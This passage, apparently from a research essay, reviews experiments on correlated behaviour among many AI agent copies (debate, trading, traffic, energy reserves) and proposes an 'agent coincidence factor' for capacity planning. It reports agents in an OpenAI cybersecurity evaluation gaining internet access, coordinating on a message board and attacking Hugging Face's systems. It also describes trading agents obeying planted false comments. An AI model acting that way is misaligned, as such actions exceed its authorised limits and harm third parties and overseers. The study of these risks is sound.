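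As with the yes-or-no actions described earlier, the copies' answers are independent on any one question but correlated across questions. Copies would agree 97 percent of the time if the model gave its most common answer to each question about 98.5 percent of the time. That answer changes from question to question but is the same for every copy, so whether one copy is right strongly predicts whether the others are. Adding copies gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but it does not correct that answer when it is wrong.

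Agents in a fleet handle many different inputs, so a planner needs to know how correlated their behavior is across inputs. An experiment that repeats one prompt a thousand times measures only sampling randomness, and its author could wrongly conclude that the agents are independent.

Models' errors are correlated partly because some questions would be hard for anyone, and estimating that part from the models' own answers is unreliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used human labels as the benchmark. Nine models from seven developers each judged whether the first sentence in 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the right answer. The models never communicated, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent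 ones.

Kohli then grouped the pairs by how much the people had disagreed and shuffled each model's errors within each group, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the models. The average correlation fell to 0.06. Most of the overlap therefore came from something other than difficulty as people experience it, such as the models' shared tendency to label pairs as contradictions when people did not. The groups are coarse, so difficulty still varies within each one, and 0.06 probably understates the effect of difficulty.

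### Predicting thirty agents from five

Bertalanič and Fortuna also offer a way to avoid running the full team. They assume that the correlation in a team of N agents is c·N^(−β), where c and β are constants to be estimated. Putting this into the formula for the effective number gives

effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, the correlation is the same at every team size and the effective number levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing in proportion to N^β. Debate gave a β of about 0 on all three tests, with limits on the effective number of 1.2 for the hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 for mathematics. Self-correction on mathematics gave a c of 0.34 and a β of 0.25, so in a large team, doubling the number of agents raises the effective number by about a fifth.

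To test the law, they estimated c and β from teams of two, three and five, then predicted the effective number of independent agents in teams of seven to thirty. The average error was 5.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.8 and 11.9 percent for the two 8-billion-parameter models. These errors are small partly because the effective number changed little as teams grew. On hard multiple-choice questions, it was 1.12 for both five and thirty debating copies. A simpler rule that holds the correlation constant did nearly as well, with errors of 6.6 to 14.1 percent.

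The method did worst on teams that mixed the three small models, with an average error of 27 percent. For such a team of thirty on the hard multiple-choice questions, the law predicts an effective number of 1.8, but the measured value was 1.3. This error is unsafe because it would lead a planner to expect more independence than the team has.

The worked example in their pilot instructions also needs checking. It lists the effective number as 93, 85 and 65 percent of the team size for two, three and five agents, and predicts an effective number of 1.72 for thirty. Fitting the law to those three percentages instead gives about 7. The most likely explanation is an error in the listed percentages, but anyone who adopts the method should test it against a larger team of their own.

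### Mixing personas and models

If copies are nearly redundant, one remedy is to make the agents differ. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks. Some teams were identical copies. In others, the agents each had their own persona (an instruction such as "You are a careful logician"), came from three different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, or both.

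When the agents voted, sixteen identical copies were right on 65.3 percent of questions. Teams whose members had different personas needed eight agents to match that, and teams whose members used different models needed four. Two agents that differed in both persona and model reached 67.7 percent.

The figure for two agents cannot come from pooling independent judgments, because two voters who disagree have no majority. If a coin toss settles the tie, the team's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, however different they are. Either the personas made the individual agents better or the tie-breaking rule helped. Larger teams provide better evidence that variety helps, because the most varied ones peaked at 76.9 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for identical copies.

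Yang and colleagues averaged their figures for identical copies across the three models, so their comparison does not show whether a mixed team beats copies of the best model. In Kohli's experiment, the panel of nine scored 72.0 percent and its best member scored 71.8 percent. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

Yang and colleagues propose a measure that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. A separate model converts each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the measure estimates how many distinct directions those lists span. On a benchmark of science questions, the measure was 1.20 for identical copies that voted. Giving the copies personas raised the measure to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while using a mix of models raised the measure only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Agents can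 apparently phrase their reasoning differently and still make the same mistakes, so differences in their text are a poor substitute for records of their decisions.

Mixing models helps less once the agents read one another's answers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed debating teams, on average across the three tests, 82 percent of pairs from the same model agreed after the last round, compared with 76 percent of pairs from different models. Thirty agents from three models were equivalent to between 1.3 and 2.3 independent agents.

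### Groups that settle on a different choice

An effective number describes how much a team agrees, but the size of the team can also change what it agrees on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game. In each round, two copies of a model drawn at random from the population each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each copy remembers only its last five encounters, and its instructions don't mention a wider population.

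With two words and five encounters, there are only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for each memory, then used these records to simulate large populations without running the model again. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on eleven pairs of words. According to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London, the populations ranged from two agents to a million.

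Almost every population settled on a single word, and the choice became more predictable as the population grew. A single copy of GPT-4o has no preference between "White" and "African". Populations of three settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs, populations of ten in 72 percent, and populations of 100 in 98 percent. Populations of 1,000 did so in practically every run.

This affects coincidence between teams as well as within them. Two separate teams of three would choose the same word about 52 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Two separate teams of 100 would do so 96 percent of the time, even with no contact between the teams. Contact within each team amplified a bias too weak to see in a single copy into a choice that nearly all large teams of the same model would share.

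The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. In one case, a single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay", a reversal that a pilot with up to five agents would have missed.

The game rewards agents for matching, which makes consensus more likely than in work where agents have no reason to agree. Flint and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents gave short reasons for their choices. The outcome again became more certain as the population grew, but they have not established whether reversals also occur in this version.

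### Correlation before contact and correlation from contact

Common cause and contagion need different remedies. If copies agree before they communicate, cutting their communication won't remove the agreement, and only changing the model, instructions or inputs can reduce it. If communication produces the agreement, a deployer can limit what the agents read. A measure of correlated behavior must therefore separate the correlation that exists before communication from the correlation that communication adds.

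Bertalanič and Fortuna's model of debate keeps the two apart. If ρ₀ is the agreement before contact, each agent reads k teammates per round, and each teammate who holds the majority answer persuades a dissenter with probability α, then after τ rounds

agreement ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ)

The formula accounts for contact only through α and the product kτ, the total number of messages read. In teams of ten working on mathematics, agreement was 48 to 54 percent after two messages per agent and 66 to 69 percent after twelve, and the way the messages were divided into rounds made little difference. The formula overstates the effect of very dense communication. The estimated persuasive effect of a single message fell from 0.062 in teams of five to 0.014 in teams of thirty.

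The estimate of how much contact between copies adds to their correlation depends on the control group. On the hard multiple-choice questions, after the adjustment for difficulty described earlier, debating copies correlated at 0.74 and copies that read unrelated text at 0.04. Self-correcting copies correlated at 0.33, although none of them could influence another. Their correlation must have a common cause that the adjustment missed, probably that revision changes which questions the model gets right. Contact therefore added 0.70 relative to the copies that read unrelated text, but 0.41 relative to the self-correcting copies.

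Other experiments use similar controls. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) includes a condition that prompts the model to reconsider its estimate without any message from a peer. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) replaces the peers' consensus with Wikipedia text of the same length. Its index falls below 1 when the agents' outputs become more alike. For GPT-4o the index was 0.80 with the real consensus and 1.08 with the Wikipedia text, so only the peers' content made the outputs more alike. For Qwen3.7-Plus the values were 0.39 and 0.89, so unrelated text may account for a small part of the effect.

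A control that only removes the conversation can overstate the effect of interaction. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of a model private briefs about a budget and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. The copies filled in a short, unrelated personality questionnaire before and after the conversations. In one of two scenarios, the total change in their five trait scores averaged 1.68 points, compared with 0.76 for copies that had the briefs but never talked. Copies that wrote the same amount without a partner changed by 1.45 points, so about three quarters of the apparent effect of interaction occurred without a partner. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. The figures for the second scenario were nearly the same.

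Even if every agent changes, their changes may be uncorrelated. Zheng and colleagues also estimated the correlation between members of the same team, which ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 across the four main combinations of scenario and condition. At a correlation of 0.13, a team of eight agents provides about as much information as four independent agents. They recommend treating each interacting team as one observation, which is safe even where the correlation is small.

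When agents are already at work, differences in their start times can replace a control group. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 trading agents on four recent models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, for seven trading days in October. The agents worked in groups of ten, and only some groups could exchange posts or notes. Each morning a queue started the agents in an order unrelated to their earlier behavior. Two agents that started within a minute of each other could not see each other's new posts, while an agent that started much later could see the earlier one's.

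Among pairs of agents that started together, 14 percent shared a new phrase of at least eight words. These phrases must have come from common inputs, such as the same research results. The share was about 7 percentage points higher when the later agent could see the earlier agent's post. Seeing the post had no detectable effect on that morning's trades (an estimated 2.4 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 9.3).

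Over the whole week, communicating groups on two of the four models had far more overlap in their stocks than the isolated group did. Excluding a fund that tracks 500 large US companies, two accounts on DeepSeek V4 Pro had 30 to 40 percent of their money in common holdings when groups communicated, compared with 14 percent in isolation. Each combination of model and communication rule had only one group, so part of that gap could be due to chance.

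All 50 Opus agents bought the chipmaker TSM, even the ten that could not communicate. Five of those ten bought it at the same price in the same second, at the market's opening.

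## Experiments with agents in shared markets and on shared resources

When fifty copies of an agent buy the same stock, each purchase raises the price for the rest, whereas copies in a debating team can agree without interfering with each other. Several research groups have had agents act together on one price, one road or one store of energy. These experiments most closely resemble load on a feeder, because the agents' actions add up to a single quantity that has a limit.

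### Seven models in the same 64 scenarios

The variance floor described earlier comes from a panel in which Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. For each model, they averaged five orders per scenario and fitted a straight line relating its orders to the gap. They then correlated the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models.

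Capability predicted this correlation and a shared developer did not, whether the researchers measured capability with exam-style questions or with users' votes between rival answers. Together, capability and developer accounted for about half of the variation between pairs.

The panel of models is too small to support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that buying models from more developers does not address the main cause of correlation. Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects six results, yet the reported significance levels treat the pairs as independent. The paper's text also gives the number of models as seven, while its appendix lists eight, two from each of four developers. Whichever seven were used, only three pairs share a developer. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer did raise agreement.

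Because the line accounts only for the gap, the unexplained part of an order can include a sensible reaction to an analyst's opinion as well as mistakes. Two models that both read the opinion correctly will therefore look correlated.

Averaging five orders also hides most of the random variation between runs, which matters to anyone who deploys many instances. Suppose randomness makes up half the variance in the unexplained part of a single order. Averaging cuts the random variance to a fifth, so a correlation of 0.48 between two models' averages would correspond to only 0.29 between their single orders. Single orders from two instances of the same model would have a correlation of 0.5, because the instances share everything except the random part. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) keeps instances separate. Its mixed markets contain five instances of each of three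 small models, and it counts joint action within a three-round window.

### One price that all the agents move

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 in round 33 and drops to $90 in round 66. Some of the traders are copies of one language model, which see the price and a noisy estimate of the true value. The rest are noise traders, who place random orders. After each round the price moves as follows:

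new price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) ÷ N

Here N is the number of traders, and δ measures how strongly their orders move the price. Purchases and sales cancel out, so if a hundred traders all act in the same round, and half buy and half sell, the price doesn't change.

Agreement is useful when the traders correctly see the gap between price and value. If each trader orders λ shares per dollar of gap, the next round's gap is 1 − δλ times the present one. With δλ = 0.5, a price that is $20 too low is $10 too low after one round and $5 too low after two. With δλ = 1.8, it goes from $20 too low to $16 too high, and when δλ is above 2, the swings grow. Identical traders can therefore stabilize a deep market, where δ is small, and destabilize a thin one.

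In the simulation, the average price error fell as the researchers replaced noise traders with language models. When only language models traded, the error was lowest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed the largest orders for a given gap (λ = 1.51, error $1.33). It was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which placed smaller orders (λ = 1.15, error $2.10). Ross and colleagues add that instability at the worst moments increased even as the average error fell.

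Random traders are easy to beat. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) instead compares language-model agents with people, in auctions where buyers and sellers both post offers. Markets of agents settled at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people.

In a further test, Ross and colleagues showed every language-model trader the same eight comments each round, all saying the displayed estimate of value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the true value rose to $120, a trader who believed the comments would put it at about $92 to $96. If the price was still near $100, the trader would sell when buying was needed to correct the price. The price error grew with the share of language models in the market. With no noise traders left, it was five to seven times the error with noise traders alone. When the comments were mixed and neutral, all three models still did better than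 the noise traders.

The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test measures the damage when agents follow a bad instruction and shows little about how often they would believe false news. Each condition had only three runs. The experiment also never gave different agents different false comments, so it cannot separate the harm done by the errors from the harm done by their coinciding.

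Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied a crash that needs no false information. They measured how three recent models trade a position, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that follow those decisions. In a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from share prices, the price fell by 9.2 percent without the agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall. The extra fall disappeared when the agents had either an automatic order freeze that does not wait for the model or fixed loss limits outside the model. Both controls cap the agents' combined load, as a fuse does, without making the agents less alike.

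### Seven agents and a fixed capacity

A market can absorb one more order at a slightly worse price, but some shared resources have a fixed capacity, such as a station with two car chargers. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete over hundreds of rounds for a resource that can serve only C of them at once.

Each agent runs a small, old language model with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In each round, the model reads how many agents requested access in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A program converts the prediction into the probability that demand will fit within C, and a weighted coin flip decides whether the agent requests access. A setting called the disposition controls whether the agent follows its model's forecast or acts against it. Agents that learn adjust this setting by trial and error,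 and in one version they also form groups with agents of similar disposition.

When C, the number of agents the resource could serve, was below about half the population, the populations with different models and learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population. When C was well above half, they almost never overloaded it. The crossover was at about half with both 11 and 15 agents. Forming groups reduced overloads when capacity was scarce but increased them when it was plentiful. With 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve 40 percent of them, and raised it by 8.9 points when the resource could serve 67 percent.

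Johnson explains the benefit of groups by summing the squares of the bloc sizes. Suppose that the members of a bloc all request access or all hold back, with equal probability, and that the blocs act independently. A bloc of s agents then adds s²/4 to the variance of demand, so the total variance is proportional to the sum of squares. This sum is 7 for seven independent agents and 49 for a single herd of seven. Johnson's agents usually split into blocs of three, three and one, which gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Dividing 49 by the sum gives the effective number, which is 7 for the independent agents, 2.6 for the three blocs and 1 for the herd.

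The two larger blocs are not independent, because one tends to follow the forecasts and the other to oppose them. If one bloc of three requested access exactly when the other held back, demand would always be three or four, depending on the seventh agent. A capacity of one or two would then be overloaded in every round and a capacity of four or more in none, so the crossover would fall near 3.5, half the number of agents. The real blocs don't oppose each other this exactly, but at a capacity of one the grouped agents still overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds.

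The simplest population had the lowest overload under scarcity. Johnson labels it "Identical LLMs" and recommends identical cheap software for seven cars that share two chargers. The experiment does not support this advice, because no language model makes decisions in that population. Each agent requests access independently with probability C/7, where C is the capacity, so average demand equals capacity. By the binomial formula, a capacity of one is overloaded in 26 percent of rounds. The calculated population of identical models that learn did worst under scarcity. The result supports independent random choices tuned to the capacity, much like the random start times that kept the German cars from charging together.

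When capacity is abundant, the grouped agents have a low overload rate but leave part of the resource idle, which the overload rate does not measure. Their demand stays at around three or four even when the resource could serve five or six. Coin flips tuned to a capacity of five would overload the resource in 36 percent of rounds, because average demand would equal capacity.

Larger models have also done worse than coin flips. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) told four agents that a shared resource had capacity for two. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models from the same developers did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, the rate would be 31.25 percent. The comparison between large and small models is weak because their personality instructions and sources of randomness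 may also have differed.

In their runs with three agents and a capacity of one, agents instructed to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89 percent of rounds, even though the researchers' diversity score, calculated from the correlations between agents' actions, was 2.98 out of a possible 3. Correlation measures whether agents vary together around their own averages, and these agents hardly varied because they requested access about 90 percent of the time. Even three independent agents that each request access in 80 percent of rounds would overload a capacity of one about 90 percent of the time. The score also sets undefined correlations to zero, so an agent that always requests access counts as uncorrelated with the others.

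Copies of a model might avoid collisions by reasoning about how their counterparts think. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that the other players were running the same model, and did not let the players communicate. The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two frontier models consistently beat it in two-player games, but performance fell substantially in games with four or more interchangeable agents.

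### A warning that fills one road

Coin flips also work because no agent bases its choice on a guess about the others. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied agents that do guess. Every day, 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini each chose one of two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so if drivers split evenly, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. Each copy knew its own last five trips and was asked to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers varied the daily message that all copies received.

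| Daily message | Average share choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Typical travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 min |
| Name of the less crowded road | 54% | 64 min |
| The name, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 4% | 95 min |

Without a message, almost every copy left yesterday's slow road, so the jam switched roads each day. With the warning, almost every copy expected the others to switch and stayed where it was. About 96 percent stayed on one road for 100 rounds, although any one copy could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. The model and the number of agents were the same throughout, so one added sentence moved the population from near balance to near-total coincidence.

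The effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither population locked onto one road. When the researchers let GPT-5.4-mini reason before it answered, travel time under the warning was 70 to 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna with its default amount of reasoning locked onto one road in all ten runs, even when the message contained no warning. More reasoning therefore does not reliably decorrelate agents.

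In groups of 20 people, travel time was about 62 minutes both with the warning and with yesterday's travel times. Throughout the session, some people usually took the less crowded road and others usually avoided it. The copies had no lasting differences this large. This mix of habits is a plausible reason for the even split, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

Sending different messages to different copies also reduced travel time. In groups of 20 copies that normally received yesterday's travel times, travel time was 71 minutes when none got the warning, 65 minutes when five did and 95 minutes when all did. The warned copies avoided the road the others favored, so the two tendencies partly offset each other.

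When people and copies shared the roads, the people learned to take the road that the copies avoided. In groups of 15 copies and five people, the copies' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. If real agents behaved this way, their correlation would mainly harm the users who had delegated the choice to them.

### A reserve that agents can drain

Energy that agents draw from a store tonight may be missing tomorrow, whereas a traffic jam does not use up the road. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model manage four simulated electricity users that also generate power. Each user needs 10 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so the four together are 11 kWh short. They can draw this from a shared 60 kWh reserve that starts half full.

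The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. The researchers set this maximum refill to 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round and kept everything else the same. They asked each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted and explained that heavy draws would reduce the reserve's future capacity. Agents could not communicate or see each other's draws, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs per model in each condition and 180 in total.

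When the maximum refill was at least 11 kWh, all three models kept the reserve at or very near the level where it refills fastest. When the maximum was 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied it. Requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.04 to 1.48 times the maximum refill, depending on the model. The agents then had to buy expensive power from the grid, and more than 93 percent of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

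The agents could have avoided depleting the reserve, since the shortfall of 1.83 kWh a night is about 15 percent of the 12 kWh that the four users could switch off. The researchers also calculated a common policy that sustains the reserve under every refill rate. Even agents that cared only about their own supply would have sustained it if they had given enough weight to later rounds. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models.

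This experiment does not measure correlation, and if the four users had drawn the same total on different nights, the reserve would have drained at about the same pace. A coincidence factor describes simultaneous demand, so it suits a limit on flow, such as a cable's rating. For a limit on accumulated use, such as a reserve or a monthly computing budget, the planner needs the total. The four users also had identical needs, and no group mixed models, so the experiment cannot show whether different models would have preserved the reserve.

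### From the experiments to deployed agents

Agreement scores leave out the capacity that agents share, the direction in which their actions push it, and the feedback from those actions to later decisions. Feedback affects how well a planner can predict the peak. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapts an experiment in which people chose among 48 songs. Each song's share of the choices was nearly the same across populations when agents chose independently, but differed between populations for all 13 models when agents could see earlier choices. A planner can therefore estimate a common-cause peak by testing one population, but needs many runs to find the range of peaks that contagion can produce.

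All of these experiments run in rounds in which every agent decides once, so the design puts the decisions in the same interval. Deployed agents start at different times and take different lengths of time to act, which may spread out their load even if they all reach the same decision. Using the 96 percent from the road experiment as a coincidence factor therefore assumes that every driver sets off at once. But an event that triggers many agents together, such as a market's opening, can recreate the conditions of a round.

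The populations are also more uniform than most real ones. Copies in a group usually received nearly the same instructions, whereas real deployers write their own instructions and give agents different tools, budgets and permissions. Those differences could lower the correlation, but the experiments that mixed models or personalities do not show by how much. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and no experiment had more than 50 agents making live decisions. Wang and Saxena's 400 agents followed decisions that the researchers had measured beforehand.

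Wang and Saxena note that the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. The experiments can suggest which events might make such accounts trade together, but finding out how many do would require the accounts' order records.

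## What a coincidence factor for AI agents would measure

The agent coincidence factor is the largest share of a population of agent instances that takes a given kind of action within the same time window. To measure it, an analyst would have to decide which actions to count, over what length of time, and against which limit, as electrical engineers do when they define a coincidence factor. Even an analyst who had the order records of 150,000 trading accounts would have to make these choices. No published work appears to define an equivalent for AI agents, so this factor is a new construction, and nobody has yet estimated it for a deployed population.

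### Translating the terms

| Electricity | AI agents | Example: a customer-service operation |
|---|---|---|
| Household or device | Agent instance | One copy that talks to customers |
| Kilowatts | A countable action, or its cost | A refund, or its value in dollars |
| Demand interval | Time window | 15 minutes |
| Rating of the cable or transformer | Capacity of whatever absorbs the actions | A desk that can check 200 refunds per window |
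| Customer class | Model family | Copies that share a developer or base model |

The unit depends on the absorber. Reviewers who check refunds one at a time need the number of refunds, while the finance department needs their total value. For an insurer, the unit is a claim and the absorber is the capital that pays it. The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the broker Aon, thinks insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not a thousand or more claims that all stem from the same AI provider's mistake.

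The absorber also determines the window, which should be about as long as an action can safely wait. A sell order needs a buyer within seconds, while a refund can wait 15 minutes for a reviewer.

The hardest choice is which instances to count as the population. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation gained internet access and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Graber (2026) collects the counts in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 684 attacked. The attackers were less than 4 percent of all the agents but 57 percent of those on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

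The first share is needed to predict how many of the next 50,000 agents will attack, provided that a similar fraction finds a board. The other two are needed to decide whether to let agents use the same board. Anyone who publishes a factor should therefore state which instances it includes and what they had access to.

### Four quantities

Suppose N instances are running, and A of them take the action in a given window. The agent coincidence factor is

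agent coincidence factor = highest A in the record ÷ N

The coincidence factor helps with decisions about capacity, such as how many reviewers to hire or servers to rent. If each instance acts at most once per window, multiplying the factor by the number of instances gives the peak number of actions that the reviewers or servers must handle in a window. If instances can act several times, or some actions create more load than others, the analyst can use the electrical formula unchanged and divide the highest combined load by the sum of the instances' individual maximum loads.

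The second quantity is the share of instances that act on the same input x:

same-input share = instances that act when given x ÷ instances given x

This is a measured value of θ(x), the probability that an instance acts on input x. It helps a deployer decide whether to release something that all the instances will read, such as a new instruction, because the deployer can test it on copies first. The coincidence factor, by contrast, is calculated from records of past behavior.

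*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses a similar measure, the agreement score, which is the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer. It also gives a margin of error for k runs, √(ln(2/δ)/2k), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 14 percentage points for 100 runs and 4 points for 1,000. If 95 of 100 copies act on an input, the deployer can be confident that at least 81 percent of a large population would act on it. The margin is valid only if the runs don't affect one another, so it fails if an earlier run changes a database that a later one reads.

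The effective number, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), is useful for deciding how much redundancy to use, such as how many copies should vote on an answer. Redundancy can still help when the effective number is low. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 programs to one specification and ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

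The last quantity is the probability that more than a fraction f of the instances act together:

exceedance probability = windows in which A is greater than f × N ÷ all windows

Setting f to the absorber's capacity divided by N gives how often the absorber will overflow. This frequency is useful for deciding on emergency measures, such as an automatic stop or a financial reserve.

The exceedance probability must be measured separately because populations with the same pairwise correlation can have very different peaks, as the rare-trigger example showed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. The study gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers and fitted a standard statistical model to the correlation of every pair. The fitted model predicted that all 67 would be wrong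 on 2.3 percent of the problems, but they were all wrong on 5.2 percent. That is only 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

### A refund desk on an ordinary day and a bad one

Suppose a company runs 10,000 customer-service instances day and night, and each handles one conversation every 15 minutes. Each conversation has a 1 percent chance of ending in a refund, independently of the others. A human must check every refund before the company pays it, and the review desk can check 200 per 15-minute window.

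On an ordinary day, the instances issue about 100 refunds per window. Chance variation makes the busiest of the day's 96 windows reach about 125, and the busiest in a year would reach only about 145, so the desk appears to have more than enough staff.

One morning the company notifies all the instances that customers whose orders were delayed by a storm can have a refund. The notice applies to a handful of orders, but the model interprets it as covering every order placed that week. Customers ask about one of those orders in 30 percent of conversations, and the instances issue a refund in 95 percent of those conversations. The other 70 percent are unaffected, so the probability of a refund rises from 1 percent to 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.01, or 29.2 percent. The instances issue about 2,920 refunds per window until staff withdraw the notice two hours later.

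| Quantity | Ordinary day | Day of the notice | Year with one such day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent coincidence factor | 1.25% | 30% | 30% |
| Same-input share, for an order that does not qualify | 1% | 95% | 95% at its highest |
| Effective number | 10,000 | 5 | 520 |
| Probability that more than 2% issue refunds together | practically 0 | 8 windows in 96 | 8 windows in 35,040 |

The company could have measured only one quantity in the table, the same-input share, before it sent the notice. Twenty test conversations about an ordinary order from that week would have produced about 19 refunds. The coincidence factor is lower than the same-input share because most customers ask about something else.

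The effective number depends heavily on the period over which the correlation is measured. On the day of the notice, two instances' refunds correlate at 0.19, because both are much more likely to issue refunds during the same eight windows. Over the year, they correlate at 0.0018. A planner who put the yearly value into the load formula and allowed for three standard deviations would staff the desk for about 230 refunds per window, but the true peak is about 2,980.

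The event barely changes the average, which rises over the year from 100 refunds per window to 100.6. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment as the number of queries times the failure rate per query, which it presents as an approximation that assumes independence. This expected total is correct even when failures are correlated, but it gives no information about the peak.

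The exceedance probability changes the staffing decision because a desk that could check 2,500 refunds per window would overflow in the same eight windows as the desk that can check 200. Adding reviewers therefore does little to prevent overflows until the desk is about 15 times larger, although a bigger desk would clear the queue sooner. A rule in the payment system that stops automatic refunds after 200 in one window would cost far less.

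The queue also outlasts the peak. After two hours the instances have issued about 23,400 refunds and the desk has checked 1,600. Once the notice is gone, ordinary refunds take up half of the desk's capacity, so the backlog of 21,800 takes more than two days to clear. Transformers have a similar problem, because they stay hot after the load falls.

If the analyst had chosen a 24-hour window, the factor would have been 62 percent on the ordinary day and 97 percent on the day of the notice, because it would have counted every instance that issued at least one refund that day. The longer window makes the ordinary day look alarming and the day of the notice look only somewhat worse.

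Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a similar overload in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, so some cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

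In a Fortune report (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the stall to an "operational management failure" and not to a fault in the cars' software. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the cars were blocking one another, and remote assistance may struggle with such a jam if it treats each car as independent. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or staff, so nobody outside the company can calculate a coincidence factor for that evening.

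### Splitting the peak by model family

Utilities split a system's peak by customer class to see which customers cause it. For agents the equivalent is

agent coincidence factor = sum over families of (family's share of the population × share of the family that acts in the peak window)

Suppose the refund company had bought models from three families that misread the notice at different rates. The table shows a typical window while the notice is in force.

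| Family | Instances | Share that misread the notice | Refunds in the window | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 95% | 1,752 | 81% |
| B | 3,000 | 40% | 381 | 18% |
| C | 1,000 | 5% | 22 | 1% |

The total is 2,155, about a quarter less than when every instance belonged to family A, but still almost eleven times what the desk can check. The split helps staff decide what to switch off. If they suspend refunds by family A alone, the remaining 403 are double the desk's capacity, so staff need to suspend refunds by family B as well.

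The calculation must use each family's count in the window when the whole population peaks, because families can peak at different times, like the customer groups of Gálvez and colleagues. If family C misread a different notice that evening and issued 290 refunds, its own peak would be 290, but it would still have contributed 22 to the morning's peak.

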